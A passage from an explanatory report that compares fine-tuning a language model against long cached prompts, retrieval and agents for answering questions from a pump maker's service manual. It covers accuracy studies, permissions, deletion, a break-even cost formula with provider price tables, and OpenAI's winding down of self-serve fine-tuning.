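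*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a case close to the pump maker's. It used the manuals of three machines: a manual mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm that works next to people. Experts had checked the 162 safety questions and their reference answers. Two small OpenAI models answered every question three times, once with all three manuals in the prompt (about 248,000 tokens) and twice with about 8,500 tokens of retrieved passages, found by meaning in one run and by matching words in the other.

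| Correct answers | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|
| All three manuals in the prompt | 75.9% | 70.4% |
| Retrieval by meaning | 67.3% | 63.6% |
| Retrieval by matching words | 62.3% | 59.3% |

With both models combined, putting whole manuals in the prompt scored 7.7 points higher than retrieval by meaning. In 52 cases only the whole manuals led to a correct answer, and in 27 cases only the shorter prompt from retrieval did.

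All these scores are probably a bit low. GPT-5 Pro, which graded the answers, marked some wrong even though they correctly reported that the manuals didn't contain the information. The models also received only text, while much of the important information in such manuals is in diagrams, warning icons and connector layouts.

The whole-manual prompts cost 26 times as much per question, before any caching discount, and took about as long to answer. Retrieval might have closed part of the gap if it had supplied more than about 3 percent of the manuals' text. Hamilton and colleagues also cite earlier work in which retrieval beat whole documents when the software kept the passages in their original order, which a company could easily try.

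### Agents that search for themselves

Ordinary retrieval searches once. An agent, which is a model that can use tools repeatedly, can read the results, search again with other words and open the files that look promising. If a customer writes that the pump "won't suck" and the first search finds nothing, an agent can try "priming" or "air in the suction line".

*SagaScale* (2026) tested models on full-length novels, and nearly all of them did better as agents than with single-pass retrieval. Putting the whole book in the prompt did no better than either method, largely because many books exceeded the models' context windows. All three methods lost accuracy as the books got longer, and agents lost the least.

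However, an agent's own context grows with every search, so it can also run into the long-prompt problem. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents in environments of increasing size. When the description of the environment took up 8,000 tokens, most models completed over 70 percent of tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus completed 96 percent. Accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew, and the gap between frontier and open-weight models began to open at around 32,000 tokens. To address this problem in its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when the context window fills up and search its earlier windows for details the notes left out.

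The quality of the model matters too. *LongR* (2026) includes R-Search, an open search agent with 7 billion weights, which got 28.4 percent right on LongBench v2, a set of four-choice questions where guessing would get 25 percent. An agent that writes poor queries will miss the passage, as a poor index would. The pump maker should probably use the search tools only with a strong model.

### When the collection gets too big

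GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has the same input limit as GPT-6 Astra, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Up to nine manuals of the pump maker's size would fit. When a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of all its input, including the tokens below the threshold. Two manuals, at 200,000 tokens, are billed at the normal rate. Adding a third raises the number of tokens by half but triples the input bill, because all 300,000 tokens are billed at twice the normal rate.

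The conclusion is similar for accuracy. The best current models should handle lookups in almost anything that fits in the context window. On questions that combine many facts, accuracy falls enough between 128,000 and a million tokens that a company should run its own tests before relying on a prompt of half a million. The two largest collection sizes in *CorpusQA*, 4 million and 10 million tokens, exceed the context window of every model tested there, so the remaining options are retrieval and agents.

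A middle option works well for manuals. The software first identifies which product the question is about, then loads that product's entire manual into the prompt.

Hamilton and colleagues suggest something similar. They also suggest using retrieval by default and switching to whole documents when the search results look doubtful. Their own prompts included three manuals for questions about one machine. Under this arrangement, a company with 40 products and 4 million tokens of manuals needs at most 100,000 tokens at a time, except for questions that compare products.

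### Updates and citations

When the manual is in the prompt, a corrected voltage limit applies from the next question. The first request after an edit costs more because the provider's cache no longer matches the text. With retrieval, the software must also re-index the changed passages and remove the old ones. If both versions stay in the index, the model may receive two voltage limits and use the wrong one.

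A fine-tuned model needs another round of training, and even then the change may not take, as happened with the renamed library functions.

Putting the documents in the prompt also makes answers easier to check. The software can label each page with its number and instruct the model to give the page and exact sentence behind each answer. A few lines of code can then search that page for the sentence and withhold the answer if it isn't there. This catches invented quotations, but not real sentences that fail to support the answer. A fine-tuned model can also cite a page number, but it generates the number from the same weights as the answer, so the number can be wrong in the same way.

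### Permissions

Software can also decide which pages go into the prompt for each user. Retrieval systems commonly control access by filtering the documents or by blacking out sensitive fields in the answer, according to *Permit* (2026). Filtering the documents first is safer, because a model can't leak a page that isn't in its prompt. Sending every page and telling the model to keep some secret is much weaker. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, warn that models answering from a knowledge base can give users information they aren't allowed to see.

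Fine-tuned weights can't be filtered this way, because every user gets the same ones. *No More, No Less* (2026) notes that leaving something out of the prompt does not take it out of the model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) draws the strict conclusion that a company may give a fine-tuned model only to people who have access to every document in its training data. Under that rule, if Bob may not read a file, he may not use a model trained on it, whatever he plans to ask.

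A company could train a separate adapter for each group of users. With one restricted category, it needs two adapters. With five categories that employees can hold in any combination, it may need as many as 32, each with its own training runs and tests. Zhang, Sun and colleagues and *No More, No Less* both propose restricting a single model for each request by intervening in its internal computations, but customers of a hosted model have no access to those computations.

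### Deletion and memorised text

Researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce parts of their training data word for word, including people's names and contact details. Text that appears many times in the data tends to be the easiest to extract. Fine-tuning repeats its examples, often for several epochs, so a company should assume that a persistent user can extract at least some of those examples.

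Removing one document after training is difficult because the model doesn't store it in one place. Each training step changes many weights slightly, and each weight also contributes to other facts and skills. Unlearning methods train a model to stop producing certain content, but a reworded question or some further training can bring part of it back.

The dependable way to remove a document from a tuned model is to train again from the base model without it. This is at least possible with an adapter, which leaves the base model unchanged. Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service will lose that option in January, when it stops taking training jobs. After that, they can remove a document only by deleting the tuned model.

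When documents are placed in the prompt, a company can keep a file out of all later requests by deleting it and removing it from the search index. Copies can remain in logs and in answers already sent. The provider's cache may also hold the text for a short time, which with GPT-6.2 Astra is 30 minutes or 12 hours, depending on which the company paid for.

### A manual with monthly revisions and restricted pages

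Suppose the pump maker revises its manual every month, and 30 of the 250 pages, on work inside live controllers, are only for certified technicians. That is about 12,000 tokens of restricted text and 88,000 that everyone may see. A workable set-up looks like this:

1. **Label the pages.** The company stores each page with its number, revision date and access level.
2. **Check the reader.** The software looks up the person who will read the answer. If a certified technician is drafting a reply to a customer, the customer's permissions apply.
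3. **Build the prompt.** The 220 open pages come first, in order. For certified readers the software adds the 30 restricted pages after them, so that both groups share the same cached opening. The question comes last.
4. **Check the answer.** The model gives a page number and a quotation with each claim, and code verifies the quotation.
5. **Replace the pages each month.** The company swaps in the new pages, deletes the old ones and runs its test questions again.

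Doing the same through fine-tuning would take two models, one per access level, and 24 training runs a year. Between runs, both models would give last month's figures.

The tickets need the same care, even if the company fine-tunes on them only for tone and judgement. Some of the 3,000 replies will quote the restricted pages, because technicians needed them to answer certified colleagues. Under the strict rule, a model trained on those replies can't serve ordinary customers. The company has to remove those replies from the training file or keep the tuned model for certified staff.

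## What a 100,000-token manual costs by each route

Without caching, a company that keeps its manual in the prompt pays to process all of it again for every question. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives a US and European price for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, that works out to 16.5 cents for 100,000 tokens, or 1.65 cents if they come from the cache. Fine-tuning could take the manual out of the request, but the company has to pay for the tuning before the first question, and Google then charges more for every token the tuned model handles.

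### What the provider stores

In every layer, prefill computes a key and a value for each token. Attention compares the key with later queries, and the value is the information the token passes on. Both depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same 100,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical. The provider can store them after the first request and load them for the second, so the model then has to process only the customer's question.

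Changing one token near the top of the prompt prevents the cache from being used for anything after it. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* describes customers who broke their cache by putting a timestamp early in each request.

A less obvious mistake is to end the cached text after the customer's question. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the service saves one entry up to a mark that the developer places. If the mark comes after the question, the entry contains both the manual and the question, and no later request begins the same way. The company then pays a surcharge to write the cache every time and never reads from it. OpenAI warns of the same problem with the automatic setting of its newer models. In both services, the fix is to put a mark directly after the manual.

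Caching doesn't change how the model writes its answer. The manual still fills the same share of the context window, and a model that has trouble finding information in a long prompt will have the same trouble when the prompt is cached.

### Prices for reading, writing and storing

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from the cache, as a share of the input price | 10%; 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | 10%; 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5; 2.5% on Fable 5.2 | 10%; 5% on Gemini 4 |
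| Writing to the cache | 125%, or 250% for the longer lifetime | 125%, or 200% for the longer lifetime | 100%; 125% on Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen from January 12, 2027 |
| Storage | No charge | No charge | No charge for automatic caches; $1 per million tokens per hour on Flash models for caches the customer creates |
| Lifetime | At least 30 minutes, or 12 hours | 5 minutes or 1 hour, restarting with each use | Automatic: up to 24 hours, no minimum. Customer-created: 60 minutes unless the customer changes it |
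| Shortest prompt that can be cached | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens on the newest models, up to 4,096 on older ones | 4,096 tokens on recent Flash models |

The average price of a manual token is therefore

c = p × (h × r + (1 − h) × w)

where p is the ordinary input price, h is the share of manual tokens that come from the cache (the hit rate), r is the read price as a share of p, and w is the write price as a share of p. At OpenAI's usual rates, ten requests within the lifetime cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the price of processing the manual once, compared with 10 times without caching.

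Caching saves money only if questions arrive before the cache expires. If the pump maker gets a question every ten minutes and uses Anthropic's five-minute cache, each entry expires before the next question, so the company pays the write price every time, 25 percent more for the manual than without caching. The one-hour cache fixes this because each question restarts the hour. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the five-minute cache starts to save money after one read and the one-hour cache after two.

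OpenAI's 12-hour caching option is long enough for a working day. On GPT-6.1 Sol, writing the manual to the cache costs 50 cents and each read costs 1 cent. For a hundred questions in a day, the manual would cost $1.49, compared with $20 without caching.

Google doesn't promise a minimum lifetime for its automatic cache, and Google Cloud says most entries disappear well before 24 hours. A company that wants a guaranteed discount has to create the cache itself and pay for storage, which costs 10 cents an hour for the manual on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each cached read saves about 15 cents, so the savings cover the storage cost if at least two questions arrive every three hours.

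The next table shows the cost of a request with a 2,000-token question and a 500-token answer, based on OpenAI's November price list and the current Anthropic and Google lists. The 2,000 tokens leave room for instructions and earlier correspondence. The table leaves out the occasional cache write and any reasoning tokens, and assumes that all the models split the text into the same number of tokens.

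| Cost of 1,000 requests | Question and answer only | With the manual, cached | With the manual, not cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.45 | $1.45 | $10.45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.45 | $7.25 | $52.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $9.00 | $19.00 | $209.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $7.50 | $22.50 | $157.50 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $13.50 | $28.50 | $313.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $18.00 | $38.00 | $418.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $36.00 | $56.00 | $836.00 |
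| GPT-6 Astra | $45.00 | $145.00 | $1,045.00 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 looks expensive next to GPT-6 Luna because Anthropic multiplies its prices by five once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached tokens. The manual and question together total 102,000 tokens. If the pump maker cut six pages from the manual, the middle figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 would drop from $7.25 to about $1.43.

### The break-even formula

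A long-prompt request costs D × c + A, where D is the number of document tokens, c is their average price per token after caching, and A is the cost of the question and answer at the base model's price. A request to a tuned model that no longer needs the document costs m × A, where m is the tuned model's price as a multiple of the base model's. Tuning also costs a fixed amount F, however many questions arrive.

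After N requests, the long prompt has cost N × (D × c + A) and the tuned model F + N × m × A. The two are equal when

N = F / (D × c − (m − 1) × A)

Each request to the tuned model saves D × c because the prompt omits the manual, but costs an extra (m − 1) × A because the question and answer are billed at a higher rate. If the extra cost is at least as large as the saving, the bracket is zero or negative, and tuning never pays for itself, however many requests come in.

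Take some round prices: $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 for cached ones and $12 for output. (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview costs exactly this, but Google doesn't offer it for tuning.) Then:

- The question costs $0.004 and the answer $0.006, so A is $0.010.
- Reading 100,000 cached tokens costs $0.020, so a long-prompt request costs $0.030.
- With m = 1.5, a tuned request costs $0.015, which saves $0.015.
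- With F = $5,000, tuning breaks even after about 333,000 requests.

For a 10,000-token document, the cached read costs only $0.002 and the whole long-prompt request costs $0.012, which is less than any request to the tuned model. At these prices, tuning can save money only if the document is longer than 25,000 tokens, or roughly 60 pages of the pump manual.

The result is very sensitive to the read discount. When OpenAI introduced caching in 2024, the discount was 50 percent. Today's discounts run from 90 to 97.5 percent, and here is the same 100,000-token example at each level, with everything else unchanged:

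| Price of a cached token, as a share of the input price | Requests before tuning breaks even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53,000 |
| 10% | 333,000 |
| 5% | 1,000,000 |
| 2.5% | Never |

Two years of cheaper caching have removed much of the cost argument for fine-tuning on documents of this size. The comparison is hypothetical for Fable 5.2, which has the 2.5 percent rate, because customers can't fine-tune it.

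### Gemini 3.5 Flash, sold both ways

Gemini 3.5 Flash can be used as a base model or tuned. In US and European regions, the base model costs $1.65 per million input tokens, $0.165 per million cached input tokens and $9.90 per million output tokens, and a tuned version costs 1.5 times as much. At these prices, the question and answer cost $0.00825 on the base model and $0.01238 on the tuned one.

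Under Google's price list, tuned models cost 1.5 times the base price on regional endpoints and the base price on the global endpoint. But Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists only US and EU endpoints for serving tuned models, so in practice customers pay the higher price, at least after reinforcement learning fine-tuning.

The two documents also differ on whether the multiple applies to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The price list shows the multiple for three models, and 3.8 Flash isn't one of them, while the tuning guide applies it to every model from Gemini 3 on. At the prices that start in January, the break-even is 303,000 requests under the price list and 391,000 under the tuning guide.

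The table compares several set-ups on Gemini 3.5 Flash with the tuned model, which costs $12.38 per 1,000 requests, again with F at $5,000.

| Set-up on the base model | Cost of 1,000 requests | Requests before tuning breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Whole manual, never cached | $173.25 | 31,000 |
| Whole manual, 60% of reads cached | $84.15 | 70,000 |
| Whole manual, 90% cached | $39.60 | 184,000 |
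| Whole manual, always cached | $24.75 | 404,000 |
| Retrieval, 8,500 tokens of passages | $24.78 | 403,000 |
| Retrieval, two pages of the manual | $12.07 | Never |
| A 10,000-token extract, always cached | $9.90 | Never |

Fine-tuning compares best with long prompts when the cache hit rate is low. Sixty percent is a realistic low figure, because one of OpenAI's coding customers had that rate before changing a routing setting raised it to 87 percent. OpenAI also gives examples of about 70 percent for a system that grades conversations and over 90 percent for an agent. The pump maker should get a higher rate than the grading system, since the manual makes up nearly all of its prompt. If its rate is as low as 60 percent, though, moving a cache mark is much cheaper than training a model.

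At 100 questions a day, reaching the break-even point of 404,000 requests would take 11 years. A company that small would also pay to write the manual to the cache each morning and store it. Keeping it cached for ten hours a day would add about 1.2 cents per question in total and lower the break-even point to 208,000 requests, which would still take nearly six years. The provider will probably have withdrawn the base model and the tuned version by then.

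Longer answers make tuning less cost-effective, because the price multiple applies to output as well. If the model writes 2,000 reasoning tokens before its 500-token reply, the break-even with a fully cached manual rises from 404,000 to about two million requests. At 3,000 output tokens per request, including reasoning, tuning never breaks even.

A company that doesn't need to keep its data in one region can run the base model on Google's discounted global endpoint for $1.50 per million input tokens. The tuned model costs $2.475 per million, 1.65 times as much, which puts the break-even at 494,000.

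### Retrieval as the third line

A request with retrieval costs R × p + s + A, where R is the number of tokens in the retrieved passages, p is the ordinary input price and s is the search fee. The passages change with every question, so the company pays the full input price for them. Google charges $2.50 per 1,000 searches of a customer's own data, and OpenAI's file search tool costs the same. Indexing the whole manual for search costs about 2 cents with Google's newest embedding model.

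The 8,500 tokens in the table are the amount that Hamilton and colleagues retrieved in their test on machine manuals, where retrieval cost far less than sending whole manuals uncached. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fully cached manual of 100,000 tokens costs almost the same as retrieval, because ten cached tokens cost as much as one fresh token.

On Claude Fable 5.2, forty cached tokens cost as much as one fresh token. Reading the whole manual from cache costs 2 cents, while 8,500 tokens of fresh retrieved passages cost 6.8 cents, so a company that uses retrieval to save money on this model may be spending more. Retrieval is still cheaper when the search is precise, when questions arrive too rarely to keep a cache alive, or when the collection is much larger than one manual.

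### Equal accuracy

The formula assumes that the tuned model answers as well without the manual as the base model does with it. The experiments on teaching facts by fine-tuning give little reason to expect that for a service manual. If a wrong answer costs the pump maker $20 of a technician's time, one extra wrong answer in about 1,600 cancels everything that tuning saves on Gemini 3.5 Flash with a cached manual.

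Tuning saves no money if the manual stays in the prompt, as it does in the mixture described earlier, where only the tickets are in the weights. If Google raises the price of cached tokens in proportion to its other prices for tuned models, as OpenAI does for GPT-4.1 (75 cents per million tuned, 50 cents untuned), a thousand requests would cost $37.13 instead of $24.75. A company may still accept the higher cost for better diagnoses or a more consistent tone.

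### What the fixed cost contains

Training is the cheapest part. Google charges $10 per million training tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash and counts the dataset once per epoch. The 3,000 tickets total 1.2 million tokens, so four epochs cost $48. OpenAI charges $25 per million for GPT-4.1, so the same job costs $120 for existing customers who can still start one.

The rest of F is mostly people's time:

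- **Preparing the data.** Someone has to remove wrong diagnoses, outdated parts and replies that quote restricted pages. At two minutes a ticket that is 100 hours, or $4,000 at $40 an hour.
- **Repeated training runs.** The first settings are rarely the best ones. Microsoft sells half-price training on capacity it can reclaim at any time, and gives the cost of running many experiments as the reason.
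- **Testing.** A technician has to grade the tuned model's answers against the base model's. If the customer has Google's evaluation service run during tuning, Google bills each evaluation as a batch job. A long-prompt system needs tests as well, so only the extra work belongs in F.
- **Retraining.** The company has to train again whenever the manual changes, and again when the provider retires the base model.

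Getting the manual into the weights adds to the cost. If the pump maker used Yang and colleagues' method to expand it into 35 million tokens, generating them with Gemini 3.5 Flash in batch mode would cost about $160, and one epoch of training on them would cost another $350. That is affordable once, but less so if repeated every month.

Suppose the first version costs $5,000 and each of eleven monthly updates costs $500 in training and testing. Fine-tuning then costs $10,500 in the first year, and the company needs 848,000 requests that year, or about 2,300 a day, to break even against a fully cached manual.

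Prices also change faster than most companies can recover a fixed cost. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that family, by roughly 80 percent three weeks after launch. If all the prices in the formula fall by 80 percent, the break-even number rises fivefold, because the fixed cost stays the same while each request saves a fifth as much. Price increases lower it. Google is selling Gemini 3.8 Flash at half price until the end of December, so a break-even calculated with the promotional prices will be about twice as high as one calculated in January.

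### A small tuned model in place of a large one

So far the tuned model and the prompted model have been the same size, but many companies tune a small model to do a job that would otherwise need a large one. In that case, the break-even number of requests is F divided by the difference in cost per request between the large model and the tuned small one.

Gemini 4 Neon with a cached manual costs $28.50 per 1,000 requests, while a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite without the manual costs $3.05. Tuning would pay for itself after about 196,000 requests, roughly half the earlier figure. But untuned Flash-Lite with the cached manual costs $5.34 per 1,000 requests, and compared with that, tuning would break even after 2.2 million requests. GPT-6 Luna with the cached manual costs $1.45, less than the tuned Flash-Lite without it.

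The saving is therefore real only if the small model fails at the task with a good prompt and succeeds after tuning. This happens particularly with judgement and output format. It is consistent with the grammar experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, where small models lagged behind larger ones when prompted but not when tuned.

The best-known commercial examples come from vendors. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (AliciaFrame, 2025), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, reports that Docusign fine-tuned the models behind its document management system and cut the cost per document by more than 50 percent, with answers twice as fast and better accuracy. Microsoft sells the tuning service, and the post announces new features for it. The post doesn't say which models Docusign used before and after, how many documents it processes, or what the tuning cost, so outsiders can't apply the formula to this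 case. It also doesn't say whether Docusign first tried the small model with a better prompt.

In the same post, Decagon, which builds customer service agents, says that small models tuned on its own data did better than larger state-of-the-art ones and ran much faster. CoStar Group tuned Ministral 3B, a small open-weight model, for home search on Homes.com. Companies like these can spread the fixed cost over very large numbers of short, similar requests. None of the cases involves looking up facts in a manual.

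### Delay before the first word and writing speed

Caching shortens prefill, so it shortens the wait for the first token. In *Prompt Caching 201*, OpenAI reports a test of 2,300 runs in which cached requests reached their first token 7 percent faster than uncached ones for prompts of 1,024 tokens, and 67 percent faster for prompts above 150,000 tokens. The pump manual is closer to the upper end of that range, so a request that took six seconds to start uncached might take two or three seconds from the cache.

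A request billed at the cached price can still be slow. OpenAI keeps the stored keys and values on individual machines and may send traffic above about 15 requests a minute to other machines. On its newer models, the customer pays the read price for the whole lifetime of the cache, but a request can still reach a machine that has to process the manual from scratch.

A company can easily avoid the slow first request of the day by filling the cache before anyone asks a question. OpenAI has a setting for this, and Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends sending a request that asks for zero output tokens, for instance while the user is still typing. The pump maker could do this each morning and after each monthly revision, paying for one cache write each time.

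A tuned model without the manual in its prompt has only 2,000 tokens to process, so it starts responding quickly every time. Google lists shorter prompts and lower latency among the benefits of tuning. The speed advantage is largest over an uncached long prompt and fairly small over a cached one. Retrieval also keeps the prompt short but adds search time.

Neither caching nor a shorter prompt speeds up decode. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs five seconds for a 500-token reply and 25 seconds if it reasons for 2,000 tokens first. Fine-tuning the same base model wouldn't shorten that time unless the tuned model writes less.

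A company can get output faster by paying more, or by using a smaller model or fewer calls. Anthropic's fast mode produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second on Claude Fable 5.2, at twice the price. Discovery Bank, another of Microsoft's customers, says it merged three steps into one with fine-tuned models and cut its response time from five or six seconds to between one and a half and two. The bank calls this a 50 percent reduction, but its figures work out to closer to 70 percent. Much of the gain probably came from dropping two of the three calls, which a better prompt can sometimes do too.

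## OpenAI opens and closes self-serve fine-tuning

A tuned model can only pay for itself if the provider keeps it running long enough. OpenAI sold fine-tuning to its API customers for about five years. In 2026 it began closing the service and shutting down the models those customers had tuned.

### Five years of additions

OpenAI first let API customers fine-tune GPT-3 in 2021. It added GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, in August 2023. By April 2024 customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). OpenAI chose which customers could fine-tune GPT-4, a stronger model.

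In August 2024, three months after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI let every paying customer fine-tune the model, which was then its flagship. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the price as $25 per million training tokens. Using the tuned model cost $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For the first month, every organisation also got a million free training tokens a day.

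The announcement featured two customers. Cosine had tuned GPT-4o on examples of software engineers at work, and its assistant solved 43.8 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, which was the best score at the time. Distyl's tuned version, which writes database queries from ordinary questions, took first place on the BIRD-SQL test. Cosine had taught the model a way of working and an output format, the kinds of training for which fine-tuning has the best record. Neither company was trying to teach the model a body of reference knowledge. OpenAI promised to "continue to invest in expanding our model customization options".

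OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in April 2025, and customers could fine-tune them almost at once. In *Announcing the GPT-4.1 model series for Azure AI Foundry developers*, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, promised fine-tuning within the week. In May 2025 OpenAI added reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for organisations that had verified their identity. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* reports that fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano opened to all paid accounts at the same time.

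GPT-5 came out three months later. Neither GPT-5 nor its smaller versions ever joined the public list, and nor did any later model. In August 2026 the newest models in OpenAI's *Model optimization* still dated from April 2025:

- the three GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning, and for a method that trains on a better and a worse answer to the same prompt
- GPT-4o for training with images
- o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning

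OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave ChatGPT, but that nothing would change in the API "at this time". In *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked what this meant for tuned versions of GPT-4o, given that nobody could tune GPT-5. Another user answered that the tunable GPT-4o had no end date and no hint of one, but it was given an end date within nine months.

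### The closing dates

On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down many older models on October 23, along with the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. The list also included tuned versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002, two older text models that OpenAI had closed to new training in October 2024. Because o4-mini was the only model open to reinforcement fine-tuning, the shutdown would end that method on OpenAI's own service even if other fine-tuning continued.

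Two weeks later OpenAI announced the end of the service itself, in three steps.

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | Everyone else |

The July step affected companies that had fine-tuned a model and then stopped using it, for instance while they cleaned up their data for a second attempt.

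Existing tuned models would keep working until OpenAI "deprecated" their base models. That wording confused people, because OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced an end date, while the model still works. A reply in another forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, explained that OpenAI meant the base model's shutdown date. The schedule supports this, since tuned versions follow the shutdown dates of their base models.

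In May, the GPT-4.1 models other than nano had no shutdown date. One developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* expected six months' notice, which OpenAI's policy promises for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. On October 14, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on January 14, 2027. The schedule lists no safety or compliance concern about them.

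No base model that customers could tune survives that date.

| Base model | Open for tuning from | Tuned versions stop | Longest possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | August 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 38 months |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | August 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | May 2025 | October 23, 2026 | 17 months |

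A customer who starts a job on the last permitted day, January 6, will have eight days to use the result. The one exception is that OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team. It doesn't give a price or say who qualifies.

The last column also affects the break-even calculation. With Gemini 3.5 Flash and a fully cached manual, tuning needed 404,000 requests to pay for itself. At the same prices, a tuned model that lasted about 640 days, as long as a tuned GPT-4.1 could, would have needed about 630 requests a day to break even, starting on the first day tuning was available. A company that took six months to prepare its data would have needed about 880 a day.

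### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained itself in an email to developers. The notes it added to its old announcements give only the arrangements for winding down. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email as saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". As a result, OpenAI saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning. (Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what goes into a model's context, so the explanation suits its business.)

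Much of this is plausible, given how cheap cached input has become. Getting a consistent format was always one of the main reasons to fine-tune, and a model that reliably follows a written description of the format doesn't need 50 examples of it.

But OpenAI's guide to model optimisation still listed four advantages of fine-tuning in August, three months after the email, and they have aged differently:

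- **More examples than fit in a prompt.** This has shrunk a lot, since 2,000 of the pump maker's 3,000 tickets now fit in GPT-6 Astra's window.
- **Shorter prompts, which cost less and start faster.** Caching has removed most of the saving.
- **No need to send sensitive data with every request.** This was always doubtful, because users can sometimes get a tuned model to repeat its training examples.
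- **A small, cheap model that does one task as well as a large one.** OpenAI's email doesn't really answer this one. Better instruction-following in GPT-5.5 is little help to a company that tuned GPT-4.1 nano because it needed thousands of quick, cheap classifications an hour.

The email describes the typical customer fairly well, but the heavy user less well. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, who thinks the market has split. A few companies, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin, train models more than ever, using their own hardware and specialists. Most others now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model without training the model itself. A self-serve tuning service falls between those two groups, so low demand for it would make sense. Some customers suspected other reasons, such as a shortage of processors, which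 OpenAI has not confirmed.

### What developers objected to

The most specific complaint came from a customer who had tuned GPT-4.1 to play a character. The customer wrote in the thread about the fine-tuned projects that a prompt combined with retrieval "isn't enough for a solid/consistent personality". The experiments suggest that fine-tuning is good at teaching style, and a personality is mostly style, made up of thousands of small word choices that are hard to put into instructions. But this is one forum post without test results, and the customer doesn't say whether a 2026 model with a long character description and 100 sample replies would do better. Someone else in the thread had tuned a model for accuracy in one profession and asked what to do now.

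Others objected to losing the work they had put into tuning. A developer with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing had been wasted, and pointed out that even before the closure only GPT-4.1 models were left for supervised training and only o4-mini for reinforcement. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread about the April list, a customer urged OpenAI to keep the tuned models, saying that many people had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" on them. Another said they would rather move to Mistral, a French company, or to Chinese or open-source models than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

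One developer disputed the claim that prompting had become cheaper, citing large price increases with OpenAI's new models in 2026. That was a fair point in May, but it is weaker now because GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for all four models closing in January, costs 10 cents per million input tokens.

OpenAI's recommended replacements have not always lasted, though. In August it was advising customers with a tuned GPT-4.1 nano to switch to the untuned GPT-5.4 nano. On October 1, three weeks before the tuned models stopped working, it announced that GPT-5.4 nano would shut down in April 2027, so customers who followed the advice have to move twice within six months.

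### The same models at Microsoft

Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for AI, hosts OpenAI's models on its own timetable. At its 2025 Build conference, Microsoft announced longer support for fine-tuned GPT-4o models, saying that not every customer could retrain and test a replacement within a few months. In April 2026, six days before OpenAI announced the end of o4-mini, Microsoft (2026) was still adding regions where customers could fine-tune the model.

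Microsoft departed most clearly from OpenAI in February 2026, when it announced on its Foundry blog that existing customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until at least the end of September and run the fine-tuned models until March 2027 (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Newcomers had until March 31 to become customers. The post also said that Microsoft would be the only company offering fine-tuning for these models from April, but OpenAI's guide still listed GPT-4o for image training in August.

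Microsoft then postponed its dates further. Under its published schedule as of June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4o until at least April 1, 2027, and GPT-4.1 until at least April 14. Tuned versions run until October 2027, about nine months longer than at OpenAI.

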